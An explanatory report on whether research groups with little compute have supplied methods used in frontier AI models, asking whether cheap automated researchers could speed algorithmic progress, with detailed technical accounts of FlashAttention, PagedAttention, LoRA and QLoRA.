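# Contributions of compute-poor researchers to frontier AI algorithms

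## Compute-poor research and how algorithmic progress is measured

Frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given date, combine many methods for structuring a neural network, training it and using the underlying hardware. Large companies developed some of these methods with computing resources that almost nobody else could afford, but others came from groups whose experiments needed only a few processors. FlashAttention, a faster way of computing a standard operation in language models, began as a modest university project, and Meta later used it in Llama 3.

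An automated researcher is an AI system that proposes ideas, writes and runs experiments, and interprets the results with little human help. If groups with few processors have supplied methods that frontier models use, many cheap automated researchers might do the same, and AI progress could speed up sharply even if total computing power stayed fixed. An essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes the feedback loop that might follow, in which better AI systems do better research and so produce better AI systems. Its author leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would hold the loop back, but doesn't rule the loop out.

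The argument for a yes runs in six steps.

1. Groups with few processors have produced methods that frontier models use.
2. Those methods account for a large part of the progress in algorithms, and not merely for a long list of small improvements.
3. Small experiments were enough to tell good methods from bad ones, because gains in small models carry over to large ones.
4. The supply of such methods depended mainly on how many able people were looking, so more searchers would have found more.
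5. Automated researchers can do this work about as well as those people, and running them takes little compute.
6. Therefore a large number of automated researchers could greatly speed up progress in algorithms with no increase in compute.

Step 1 is the easiest to establish but supports the conclusion least. It could be true while step 2 is false, if small-budget methods were numerous but expensive ones produced most of the progress. Step 3 matters because a wrong result from a small experiment wastes the large run that follows it. Step 4 would fail if extra researchers mostly rediscovered the same things. Step 5 has a less obvious drawback, because an automated researcher runs on the same kind of chip as its experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, each additional researcher leaves slightly less computing power for experiments.

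### Units of compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the computation used in a training run or a set of experiments. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that performs very many of these operations in parallel, and Nvidia's H100 is a common data-centre model. Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge general collection, and in post-training, further training shapes its behaviour and reasoning. Experiment compute is the computation a developer uses to try ideas, as opposed to the final training run or serving users.

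Converting FLOP into time takes one formula:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of GPUs × peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives the H100's peak as 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for the 16-bit arithmetic usually used in training. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation therefore deliver about 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

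*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computation behind 36 pre-training methods found in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The estimates vary widely. The experiments in the FlashAttention paper come to about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which the eight GPUs would finish in roughly two days. Those for multi-token prediction, a training objective in which a model predicts several upcoming pieces of text at once, come to 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, or nearly four years on the same machine. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the FlashAttention experiments would cost around $1,000 and the multi-token prediction experiments between $400,000 and $800,000.

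Forty per cent is optimistic for exploratory work. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with weaker memory and slower connections between chips. They also note that experiments waste more time than final runs through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed real training code on the kinds of GPUs universities own. Without tuning, the code ran about six times slower than the chips' specifications implied.

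Barnett's totals also cover only the experiments that the papers describe and leave out failures and early exploration, which may be a large omission. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared 140 papers with their first authors' survey answers. It found that 46% of these authors had used more GPUs than their paper stated, and 15% had used fewer. Some of the extra GPUs were used for experiments that the papers left out. But a group under pressure to use less compute might have reached the same result, so Barnett treats the totals as a lower bound on the compute the researchers used, not on what the discovery required.

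Measuring a budget in FLOP can also mislead because some methods need many GPUs for a short time. Testing ZeRO, which splits the data structures used to train a model across machines, took a negligible number of operations, but the hardware had a combined peak of 50,000 trillion FLOP per second, equal to about fifty H100s. A group with eight GPUs could not have run that test, even with more time.

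### How to measure an improvement

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach a given capability with less compute. Researchers usually measure it by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match a method's benefit without using the method. If a standard recipe needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text) and a new method needs 5 × 10^21 FLOP, the new method's gain is 2. Multiplying the gain by the compute actually used gives effective compute, the amount the old recipe would have needed for the same result.

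A single number is enough to describe a gain only if the gain is scale-invariant, meaning the same for training runs of every size. A scale-dependent gain changes with the size of the run, usually upwards, so a method with a gain of 1.2 in a small test might have a gain of 3 in a frontier model. Some gains shrink instead, and a promising small result disappears in the large run. Much of the argument over step 3 is about how common each pattern is.

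Researchers estimate the overall pace of progress mostly from observational data. One approach is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it over the years, and measure how quickly the compute they needed fell. Another is to fit a statistical model of compute, capability and date to data on many AI models. The Epoch AI essay collects estimates of both kinds, with central values from about 3× to 20× a year and error bars that range from barely above 1× to hundreds. Its author guesses 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2× and 50×.

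These figures are of limited use for judging compute-poor research. They combine gains from better algorithms with gains from better training data, and the essay's author suspects that better data accounts for most of the total. They also measure post-training poorly, because companies publish little about it, and they don't show how much any one method contributed. Measuring that means training models with and without the method, ideally at several sizes, which itself requires compute.

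### Four stages in the life of a method

Between a first thought and a frontier model, a method passes through four stages whose costs differ enormously.

Coming up with an idea for an algorithm takes knowledge and time but almost no compute, and a few GPUs can be enough to show that it works at small scale. Khandelwal and colleagues found that four A100s, the generation of data-centre GPU before the H100, could pre-train Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, in 18 days after careful tuning. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model would have taken 170 days on the same GPUs. Compute-poor groups whose work involves pre-training are therefore limited to models of around a billion parameters. Adapting an already trained model takes much less compute, and 70% to 80% of the academics they surveyed used GPUs for purposes such as adapting models, running them or training small ones.

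Validation at scale means testing a method on runs large enough to show whether it can be trusted in a frontier model. The Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Few compute-poor groups can afford the runs needed to identify them. The main exception is exact methods such as FlashAttention, which compute the same mathematical result as the methods they replace, with less time or memory. Nobody has to train a large model to check that they preserve its quality, although engineers may still need many GPUs to confirm the speed.

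The last stage is exploitation, the use of the method in a frontier model's final training run. Only a large developer can pay for this stage, but most of the money goes elsewhere. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, which totalled about $5 billion. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The remainder overstates spending on experiments because it also paid for synthetic data and for models that the companies never released. Still, the companies could have put more into their final runs and chose to spend several times as much on other research work, which suggests that experiments are not a minor cost.

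A compute-poor group therefore has enough compute for the first two stages, and for the third when the method is exact. Someone else has usually supplied the compute for the rest. xAI trained one version of Grok on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*. Split into sets of eight, those GPUs would give each of 12,500 automated researchers as much compute as a good university group has, but would leave none for validating their findings or running the researchers themselves.

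### The gap between universities and companies

In 2025, companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models counted in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and academia alone produced one. The selection favours large and widely cited systems, so it shows who trains models more than who invents methods. The hardware used for those models far exceeds anything in a university. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That would be on the order of two million H100s, based on the AI Index's world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

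In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted GPU details from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on language processing. Among the 2025 papers that gave a number, 36% used one or two GPUs and only 11.7% used nine or more. The median 2025 paper's hardware had a peak of 1,248 trillion FLOP per second, about what four A100s provide. That was nearly fourteen times the 2020 median, or about 1.7× growth a year. By comparison, Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the training compute of notable models has been doubling every five months, which amounts to more than 5× a year. Only 38.5% of all the papers Chen, Bao and colleagues collected gave both a GPU model and a count, and authors with unusual hardware may be more or less likely to mention it.

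Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern across a wider set of conferences between 2022 and 2024, with a median of four GPUs per accepted paper. Allen and Taufer also give four GPUs as the figure for a typical academic in November 2026, but that number comes from Khandelwal and colleagues' April 2024 survey of 50 researchers. Those respondents could typically use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Direct evidence on what academics can now obtain is older and more limited than the evidence on what they publish. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users at Australian universities, or about one for every three users.

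Public programmes ease the compute shortage for some researchers. In the United States, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre. An older programme, ACCESS, allocates time on national machines, but its current award ends in 2027. Allen and Taufer point out that the top tier of research universities took roughly three-quarters of the computing time on these shared resources from 2014 to 2023.

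*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that academic laboratories' share of the most compute-intensive models fell from around 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. A 2023 study in *Science*, summarised in Eastwood's *Study*, found that industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academia's.

### Why "academic" does not mean "compute-poor"

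Some academic groups have as much compute as industry groups, so a method from academia did not necessarily use little compute. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, industry-affiliated groups in 2021 reported hardware that was on average five times more powerful than that of other groups. But only around 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best academic set-ups, and Besiroglu and colleagues note that some were no better off than academics. Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in GPU numbers by type of employer, although companies dominated the range with the highest total computing speed. In an earlier survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, academics and industry researchers also differed little in their use of compute, and more respondents named talent than compute as a limit on which projects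 they pursued.

There are exceptions in both directions. LoRA, a way to adapt a trained model with little compute, came from Microsoft. Some academic consortia have very large machines. For example, one of the Swiss respondents to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey was expecting a national pool that turned out to hold 10,000 H100s. Four entries from Barnett's catalogue show how poorly a researcher's employer predicts the compute their work needed. The times assume eight H100s at 40% utilisation.

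| Method | Developers | Experiments (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the network design behind most language models | Company | 4.0 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention | University | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2 days |
| Finishing training on high-quality data | University | 1.25 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| Multi-token prediction | Company | 3.85 × 10^23 | Nearly 4 years |

Groups are best classified by the compute budget of their experiments, regardless of who employs the researchers. This report will call a group compute-poor if its experiments for a method fit on roughly eight data-centre GPUs, or within the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Barnett used both thresholds as hypothetical legal limits on research.

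Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) sets a much higher threshold, applying "compute-poor" to companies with about a tenth of the frontier's resources. MiniMax qualifies, with $141 million of research compute in a year, enough to rent at least 5,000 GPUs around the clock. The essay also argues that many of the most notable innovations, such as modern language models based on the Transformer, came from the organisations with the most compute. Google was rich in compute in 2017, but the experiments in its Transformer paper ran on a single machine with eight GPUs, all far slower than an H100.

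## FlashAttention and PagedAttention, two methods that use GPU memory better

FlashAttention and PagedAttention are two of the best-known methods from groups with few GPUs, and neither changes a model's mathematics. FlashAttention speeds up attention, the central operation of a Transformer, by moving less data between a GPU's slow and fast memory. PagedAttention uses less memory to store the data that a running model must keep for each user, so one GPU can serve more people. University researchers led both projects, and the largest machine in either project's experiments had eight A100 GPUs.

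### Why memory limited the speed of attention

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an attention layer, every token has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens, which gives one score per pair. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the average of the values under those weights. For N tokens with vectors of length d, leaving out a constant scaling factor:

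S = QKᵀ

P = softmax(S), row by row

O = PV

Q, K, V and O have N rows and d columns, but S and P have N rows and N columns. A layer runs several copies of this operation in parallel, each called a head. With 8,192 tokens, one head has about 67 million scores, which take 134 MB at two bytes each. If d is 64, that head's queries take only 1 MB.

Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, traced the slowness of attention to reading and writing these large matrices in GPU memory. An A100 GPU has 40 to 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which moves 1.5 to 2 TB per second. Its on-chip memory is faster, at an estimated 19 TB per second, but each of the 108 processing units has only 192 KB of it. That comes to about 21 MB in total, so a 134 MB matrix doesn't fit. Standard code therefore writes S to high-bandwidth memory, reads it back to apply softmax, writes P, and reads P back to multiply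 it by V.

Those four transfers move 537 MB per head, which takes at least 0.27 milliseconds. The two matrix multiplications need about 17 billion operations, which an A100 at its peak of 312 trillion per second would finish in 0.06 milliseconds, so the GPU spends most of its time waiting for data.

Researchers had already proposed many approximate forms of attention that skip some of the scores or compress them. Dao, Fu and their co-authors point out that many of these reduced arithmetic without running faster, because their designers ignored the time memory access takes.

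### FlashAttention tile by tile

FlashAttention computes the same output as standard attention without writing S or P to slow memory. It splits the queries, keys and values into tiles small enough for on-chip memory. It loads a tile of keys and values, computes their scores against a tile of queries, updates the output for those queries, and repeats with the next tile. A single GPU program performs all these steps, so it can discard each tile's scores as soon as it has used them.

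Softmax makes this difficult. The weight of a score s is e^(s − m) divided by the sum of e^(s − m) over the whole row, where m is the row's largest score. (Subtracting m keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the number format.) Both m and the sum depend on the entire row, but the program sees only one tile at a time. For each query it therefore keeps a running maximum m, a running sum ℓ and a running weighted total o, and corrects the old figures whenever a new tile contains a larger score:

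m_new = max(m, largest score in the tile)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) × ℓ + Σ e^(s − m_new)

o_new = e^(m − m_new) × o + Σ e^(s − m_new) × v

The sums run over the scores s and values v in the new tile. After the last tile, the output is o ÷ ℓ.

Suppose a query has scores of 2, 1, 3 and 0 against four keys, and the corresponding values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40. Each tile holds two keys.

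| Step | Maximum | Sum | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process scores 2 and 1 | 2 | 1 + 0.368 = 1.368 | 10 + 0.368 × 20 = 17.36 |
| Find a larger score, 3, and rescale by e^(2 − 3) = 0.368 | 3 | 0.503 | 6.39 |
| Add scores 3 and 0 | 3 | 0.503 + 1 + 0.0498 = 1.553 | 6.39 + 30 + 0.0498 × 40 = 38.38 |

The output is 38.38 ÷ 1.553 = 24.71, the same answer an ordinary softmax over all four scores gives. The 2022 version divided by the sum after every tile, but later versions divide only at the end, as in this example.

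Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. Standard code keeps P in memory for this pass. FlashAttention keeps only the output and the softmax statistics for each row, and recomputes the scores tile by tile. This adds arithmetic but saves time. In a test by Dao and colleagues with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium and 1,024 tokens, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention, but cut slow-memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The extra memory it needs grows in proportion to N, not N².

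The paper also derives how the traffic grows. Let M be the number of values that fit in on-chip memory. Each tile of keys and values fills a fixed share of M, so the program needs on the order of Nd/M tiles. For each tile, it passes over all the queries, which contain Nd numbers. The total traffic is therefore proportional to N²d²/M, compared with Nd + N² for standard attention. With d = 64 and 100 KB of on-chip memory, enough for about 50,000 two-byte numbers, d²/M is roughly 1/12. The formula ignores constant factors, but this ratio is fairly close to the ninefold reduction in the GPT-2 test.

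A further proof shows that no exact algorithm can improve on this growth rate for every M between d and Nd. The proof relies on the top of that range, where the bound shrinks to Nd, roughly the number of memory accesses needed to read the inputs once. It therefore doesn't rule out a better algorithm for realistic memory sizes.

Tiling and recomputation both predate FlashAttention. In *FlashAttention-2*, Dao (2023) credits the tile-by-tile softmax to a 2018 paper by Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein, and its use in attention to a 2021 paper by Markus Rabe and Charles Staats. The FlashAttention code started from an attention program in Apex, an Nvidia library. The Stanford-led group's contribution was to recognise that memory traffic was the quantity to minimise and to write a GPU program that minimised it. FlashAttention came four years after the softmax technique, which is mild evidence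 that it would have been found sooner if more researchers who could write low-level GPU code had been looking.

### The gains in training

The group ran its training experiments on a machine with eight A100s. With FlashAttention, BERT-large, an older language model, reached its target accuracy in 17.4 minutes, compared with 20.0 minutes for the Nvidia code that had set the speed record. GPT-2 small trained in 2.7 days, 1.7× faster than with Megatron-LM, a heavily optimised training library (4.7 days), and 3.5× faster than with the widely used Hugging Face code (9.5 days). All three versions of GPT-2 small finished with a perplexity of 18.2 (a measure of prediction error where lower is better), as expected if the calculation is the same.

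The saving could also be used for longer inputs. GPT-2 small trained in 3.6 days with 4,096 tokens of context, still faster than Megatron-LM with 1,024, and its perplexity fell to 17.5. In the Path-X test, a model reads an image pixel by pixel and decides whether a path connects two points. A Transformer with FlashAttention scored 61.4%, while earlier Transformers had either run out of memory or done no better than chance.

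The group had few GPUs by industry standards but many sponsors. The US National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and military research offices supported the work, as did Intel, IBM, TSMC and many other companies. Some of this support came as Google and Microsoft cloud credits.

### New versions for new chips

FlashAttention-2 was about twice as fast as the original on the same A100s. An A100's matrix-multiplication units perform 16 times as many operations per second as the units that handle everything else, so Dao removed as many of the other operations as possible. The new version also split a single long sequence across the chip's processing units, which kept more of them busy. That idea and a change in the order of the loops came from Phil Tillet's version of FlashAttention in Triton, a GPU programming language.

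On the H100, FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of the chip's peak speed. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) redesigned it for that chip in *FlashAttention-3* and made the forward pass 1.5 to 2 times as fast. An H100 can do 989 trillion matrix operations per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials, so the exponentials in softmax can take half as long as the matrix multiplications. In FlashAttention-3, one group of threads computes softmax while another multiplies matrices, then the groups swap, so much of the softmax time no longer adds to the total.

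FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on Nvidia's B200, which doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but didn't speed up the unit that computes exponentials. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes 10% to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on a different part of the chip. It also skips the rescaling step in the table above unless the running maximum has risen enough to matter, and corrects for this at the end. It ran up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN, Nvidia's own library.

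| Version | Authors' institutions | Sources of compute | Chip | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | Mostly Stanford | Stanford, with Google and Microsoft cloud credits | A100 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | Princeton, Stanford | Stanford | A100 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | Colfax Research, Meta, Nvidia, Georgia Tech, Princeton, Together AI | Meta, Together AI, Princeton | H100 | Up to 75% |
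| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | Princeton, Meta, Colfax Research, Nvidia, Georgia Tech, Together AI | Together AI, Meta, xAI, Princeton | B200 | Up to 71% |

From 2024 onwards, companies supplied authors, chips and advice, so the later work wasn't simply a small university project. Both later papers report speed tests on a single GPU, well inside the eight-GPU threshold. The authors needed access to the newest chip and to people who knew it in detail more than they needed a large amount of compute. Shah's team, for example, took one technique from Nvidia's cuDNN engineers and built on another Nvidia library. *AVO* (2026), a paper on automated search for faster GPU programs, likewise describes further improvement on FlashAttention-4 as depending on deep hardware expertise, broad exploration and repeated debugging. Automated researchers might be able to do this kind of work with little compute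 for experiments.

The limit on this kind of progress is a stronger reason for caution. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay whose author says they have no expertise in training language models, argues that engineers must keep optimising just to hold utilisation steady as chips change. The FlashAttention series fits that description well. Utilisation reached 73% on the A100, dropped to 35% when the same program ran on the H100, and then returned to 75% and 71% with two further redesigns. A program at 71% of peak can become at most 1.4 times as fast on the same chip unless someone also reduces the arithmetic or its precision. The essay also warns that if a company's compute figures already assume it will use new chips as efficiently as old ones, counting the software that makes this possible as algorithmic progress would be double counting.

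This objection applies less to the original FlashAttention, which also removed the need to store a matrix that grows with the square of the input length. That benefit carries over to each new chip. The gains available now look smaller. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) beat FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3% across 24 test cases on the B200, partly by choosing in advance the number that softmax subtracts.

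FlashAttention is now part of the standard software for AI. PyTorch, a widely used neural network framework, includes it. Nvidia has incorporated techniques from FlashAttention-4 into its cuDNN library, and newer versions of cuDNN run about as fast as FlashAttention-4. *FLAMIA* (2026), from Yandex Research, builds its 4-bit training code on a derivative of FlashAttention-4. Developers of closed models publish little about their training software, so evidence of what their newest models use is mostly indirect. For example, Meta and xAI both provided compute for the latest version of FlashAttention.

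### PagedAttention and vLLM

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Serving software stores these in GPU memory, in the key-value cache. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) calculates the cache's size for OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter open model from Meta. Each token needs a key and a value of 5,120 numbers in each of 40 layers, at two bytes per number, or about 800 KB in total. A request of 2,048 tokens can therefore need 1.6 GB. On a 40 GB A100, the model's parameters take 26 GB and leave about 12 GB for the cache, enough for seven requests of that length.

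Serving systems at the time kept each request's cache in a single continuous block of memory. A reply's length wasn't known in advance, so the systems usually reserved room for the longest possible one. In the paper's tests of these systems, only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory held token data.

PagedAttention borrows a solution from operating systems, which allocate memory in fixed-size pages that don't have to be adjacent. It divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens by default, and each request has a table listing where its blocks are. When a request fills its last block, the software assigns it any free one. A request of 100 tokens occupies seven blocks with room for 112 tokens, which wastes 12 places, whereas reserving the full 2,048 would waste 1,948. Several outputs from the same prompt can also share its blocks, and the software copies a block only when one output has to change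 it. In beam search, which develops several candidate outputs at once, sharing saved 38% to 55% of the blocks on one dataset.

Looking up scattered blocks made the attention step 20% to 26% slower than in FasterTransformer, an optimised Nvidia system. But the GPU could process many more requests together, so vLLM, the serving system that Kwon's group built on PagedAttention, achieved 2 to 4 times the throughput of earlier systems at similar latency. One of those systems, Orca, was not public, so the group wrote its own versions, including an idealised one that was given the length of every reply in advance. With request lengths from real ChatGPT conversations, vLLM sustained 1.7 to 2.7 times the request rate of even the idealised version. The advantage was smaller when a 175-billion-parameter model had plenty of spare memory and the requests were short, because arithmetic then became the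 bottleneck.

Most of the authors were at Berkeley, with others at Stanford and UC San Diego and one working independently. They ran the 13-billion-parameter models on one A100 GPU on Google Cloud, a 66-billion-parameter model on four, and the largest model on eight. To limit the cost, they cut the tests on the largest model from an hour to 15 minutes. Google, Microsoft, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others gave money or other gifts. The project also depended indirectly on Meta, which had paid to train the OPT and LLaMA models that the group used to test its software.

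*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls vLLM the most widely adopted open-source engine for running language models in production, although an automated survey is weak evidence of market share. PagedAttention lowers the cost of running models, which would include automated researchers. It does not reduce the compute needed for pre-training, so the usual measures of algorithmic progress would not capture it.

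### Why exact methods suit small groups

For an exact method, small experiments are almost by definition enough to judge the effect on model quality. The FlashAttention paper proves that the algorithm returns the same result as standard attention, so only bugs and rounding errors could make the outputs differ. Rounding errors arise because computers round numbers at every step, so a different order of operations gives slightly different results. Shah and colleagues measured these errors without training a model. They gave several attention programs random inputs, with a few large outliers like those found in big models, and compared the outputs with a 64-bit calculation. In 16-bit arithmetic, the error of FlashAttention-2 and FlashAttention-3 was 1.7 times smaller than that of standard attention, because they keep intermediate results at higher precision.

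The designer of a new optimiser or network structure has a much harder task, because such a method changes what the model learns and someone has to test it at scale. This requirement may have slowed the adoption of approximate attention. In the 2022 speed tests, some approximate methods became faster than FlashAttention on inputs longer than about 1,000 tokens. A year later, Dao wrote that most large training runs, as far as anyone could tell, still used standard attention. Disappointing speed on shorter inputs may explain part of this, but developers would also have had to check whether the approximation harmed a large model.

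A group can also develop an exact method like FlashAttention with less compute than the published experiments used. Much of the compute that Barnett attributes to FlashAttention was used to train complete models. Those runs demonstrated the speedup under realistic conditions, but the method's correctness did not depend on them.

The size of the speedup does change with scale. Dao counts the operations needed to train on one sequence as 6 × tokens × parameters + 12 × layers × width × tokens², where width is the length of the vector that represents each token and the second term covers attention. A typical Transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so attention accounts for this share of the arithmetic:

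tokens ÷ (tokens + 6 × width)

For GPT-2 small, with a width of 768 and 1,024 tokens, the share is 18%. For OPT-13B, it is 6% at 2,048 tokens and 35% at 16,384. Faster attention therefore helps less as models get wider and more as inputs get longer. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, FlashAttention-2 made training 1.4 times as fast with a context of about 2,000 tokens and 3.1 times as fast with 8,000. A company can measure the speedup for its own model by timing just a few training steps.

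Some exact methods, such as ZeRO, still need far more hardware than a small group has. Those that spread one training run across thousands of GPUs also face delays and failures that may appear only at that scale. FlashAttention and PagedAttention avoided these problems because they removed bottlenecks inside a single GPU.

The advantage also weakens when a method gives up precision to gain speed. The polynomial in FlashAttention-4 is fairly safe, since its largest error is about 0.009%, far below the 0.39% rounding error of the 16-bit format that stores the result. But the error of FlashAttention-3's 8-bit mode was nearly 50 times that of its 16-bit mode in the same test, and the paper lists the effect on large-scale training as something still to be understood. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) studies training failures that involve FlashAttention at low precision. For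 methods of this kind, somebody has to train a large model to find out whether the loss of accuracy matters, and few small groups can afford to.

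## LoRA and direct preference optimization, two cheaper ways to fine-tune models

Fine-tuning means training a pre-trained model further. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes this cheaper by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Direct preference optimization teaches a model which answers people prefer, and replaces a complicated procedure with a single loss function. Unlike FlashAttention, neither method is exact, so researchers have to test both on large models. These tests cost far less than a new pre-training run, and outsiders can run some of them on public models.

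Of the two methods, only direct preference optimization (DPO) came from a group with little compute, at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a non-profit research institute. Microsoft developed LoRA, and researchers at the University of Washington later produced a low-budget extension, QLoRA.

### How LoRA works

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. For each one, the GPUs must store its value, its gradient (which way to change it, and how strongly) and two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimiser. Hu, Shen and colleagues report in *LoRA* (2021) that this took 1.2 TB of GPU memory for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Each fine-tuned copy of the model took another 350 GB of storage.

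LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and learns only a change to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and α is a constant. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those into d numbers. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and training begins from the original model.

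Each attention matrix in GPT-3 is 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million weights. At rank 8, A and B together hold 196,608 numbers, 768 times fewer. Hu and colleagues mostly adapted only the query and value matrices. At rank 4 in all 96 layers, this means training about 19 million parameters, which fit in a 35 MB file. Only these parameters need gradients and running averages, so memory use during training fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, roughly the size of the frozen model.

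After training, a developer can add BA to W and store the result as an ordinary matrix, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Earlier "adapter" methods instead inserted extra layers, which slowed GPT-2 medium by 21% to 30% on single short inputs.

LoRA is based on a guess that fine-tuning mostly needs low-rank changes to a model's weights. Hu and colleagues took the idea from earlier work, including a 2020 paper by Aghajanyan and others, which found that pre-trained models could still learn a task when their weights could change in only a small number of directions.

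### Tests on models up to GPT-3

Hu and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They tested GPT-3 on three tasks: turning questions into database queries (WikiSQL), judging the logical relation between two sentences (MultiNLI) and summarising conversations (SAMSum). They scored the first two by accuracy and the third by word overlap with a human-written summary.

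| Method | Trained parameters | WikiSQL | MultiNLI | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
| Adapter layers | 40.1 million | 73.2 | 91.5 | 53.2 |
| LoRA, smaller | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA, larger | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

Results on WikiSQL vary by about 0.5 points between runs, so the differences there mean little. LoRA's two-point lead over full fine-tuning on MultiNLI is much larger than the noise, but it may partly reflect a poorly tuned baseline, since adapter layers beat full fine-tuning by almost as much.

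The rank hardly mattered on WikiSQL, where adapting the query and value matrices scored 73.4 with rank 1 and 73.5 with rank 64. Hu and colleagues didn't expect a small rank to be enough for every task. They wrote that retraining the whole model could certainly do better if the new task were in a different language from the pre-training data.

The smaller tests gave similar results. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, LoRA averaged 87.2 with the 125-million-parameter RoBERTa, against 86.4 for full fine-tuning. A group with a few GPUs could probably have run that test and discovered the method, but it could not have run the GPT-3 experiments. Hu and colleagues used V100 GPUs, which have at most 32 GB of memory, so eight of them couldn't hold the frozen model, and the full fine-tuning baseline needed at least 38. OpenAI had also not released GPT-3's weights. LoRA reduced the hardware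 other people needed for fine-tuning, but it didn't come from a group short of compute.

### QLoRA

LoRA still has to keep the frozen model in memory. A 65-billion-parameter model takes 130 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight, more than any single GPU of the time could hold. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stored the frozen weights in 4 bits each and trained 16-bit LoRA matrices on top. Full fine-tuning of Meta's open 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model needs more than 780 GB of memory, but QLoRA fine-tuned it on one GPU using less than 48 GB.

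Four bits can represent only 16 values. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so QLoRA's number format spaces its 16 values more closely near zero, where most of the weights lie. QLoRA divides the weights into blocks of 64 and stores a scaling factor for each block. At 32 bits each, these factors would add half a bit per weight, so QLoRA compresses them too, which saves about 3 GB on the largest model. When the GPU briefly runs out of memory, QLoRA moves optimiser data to the computer's main memory. It converts the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits for each calculation and passes gradients through them to the LoRA matrices.

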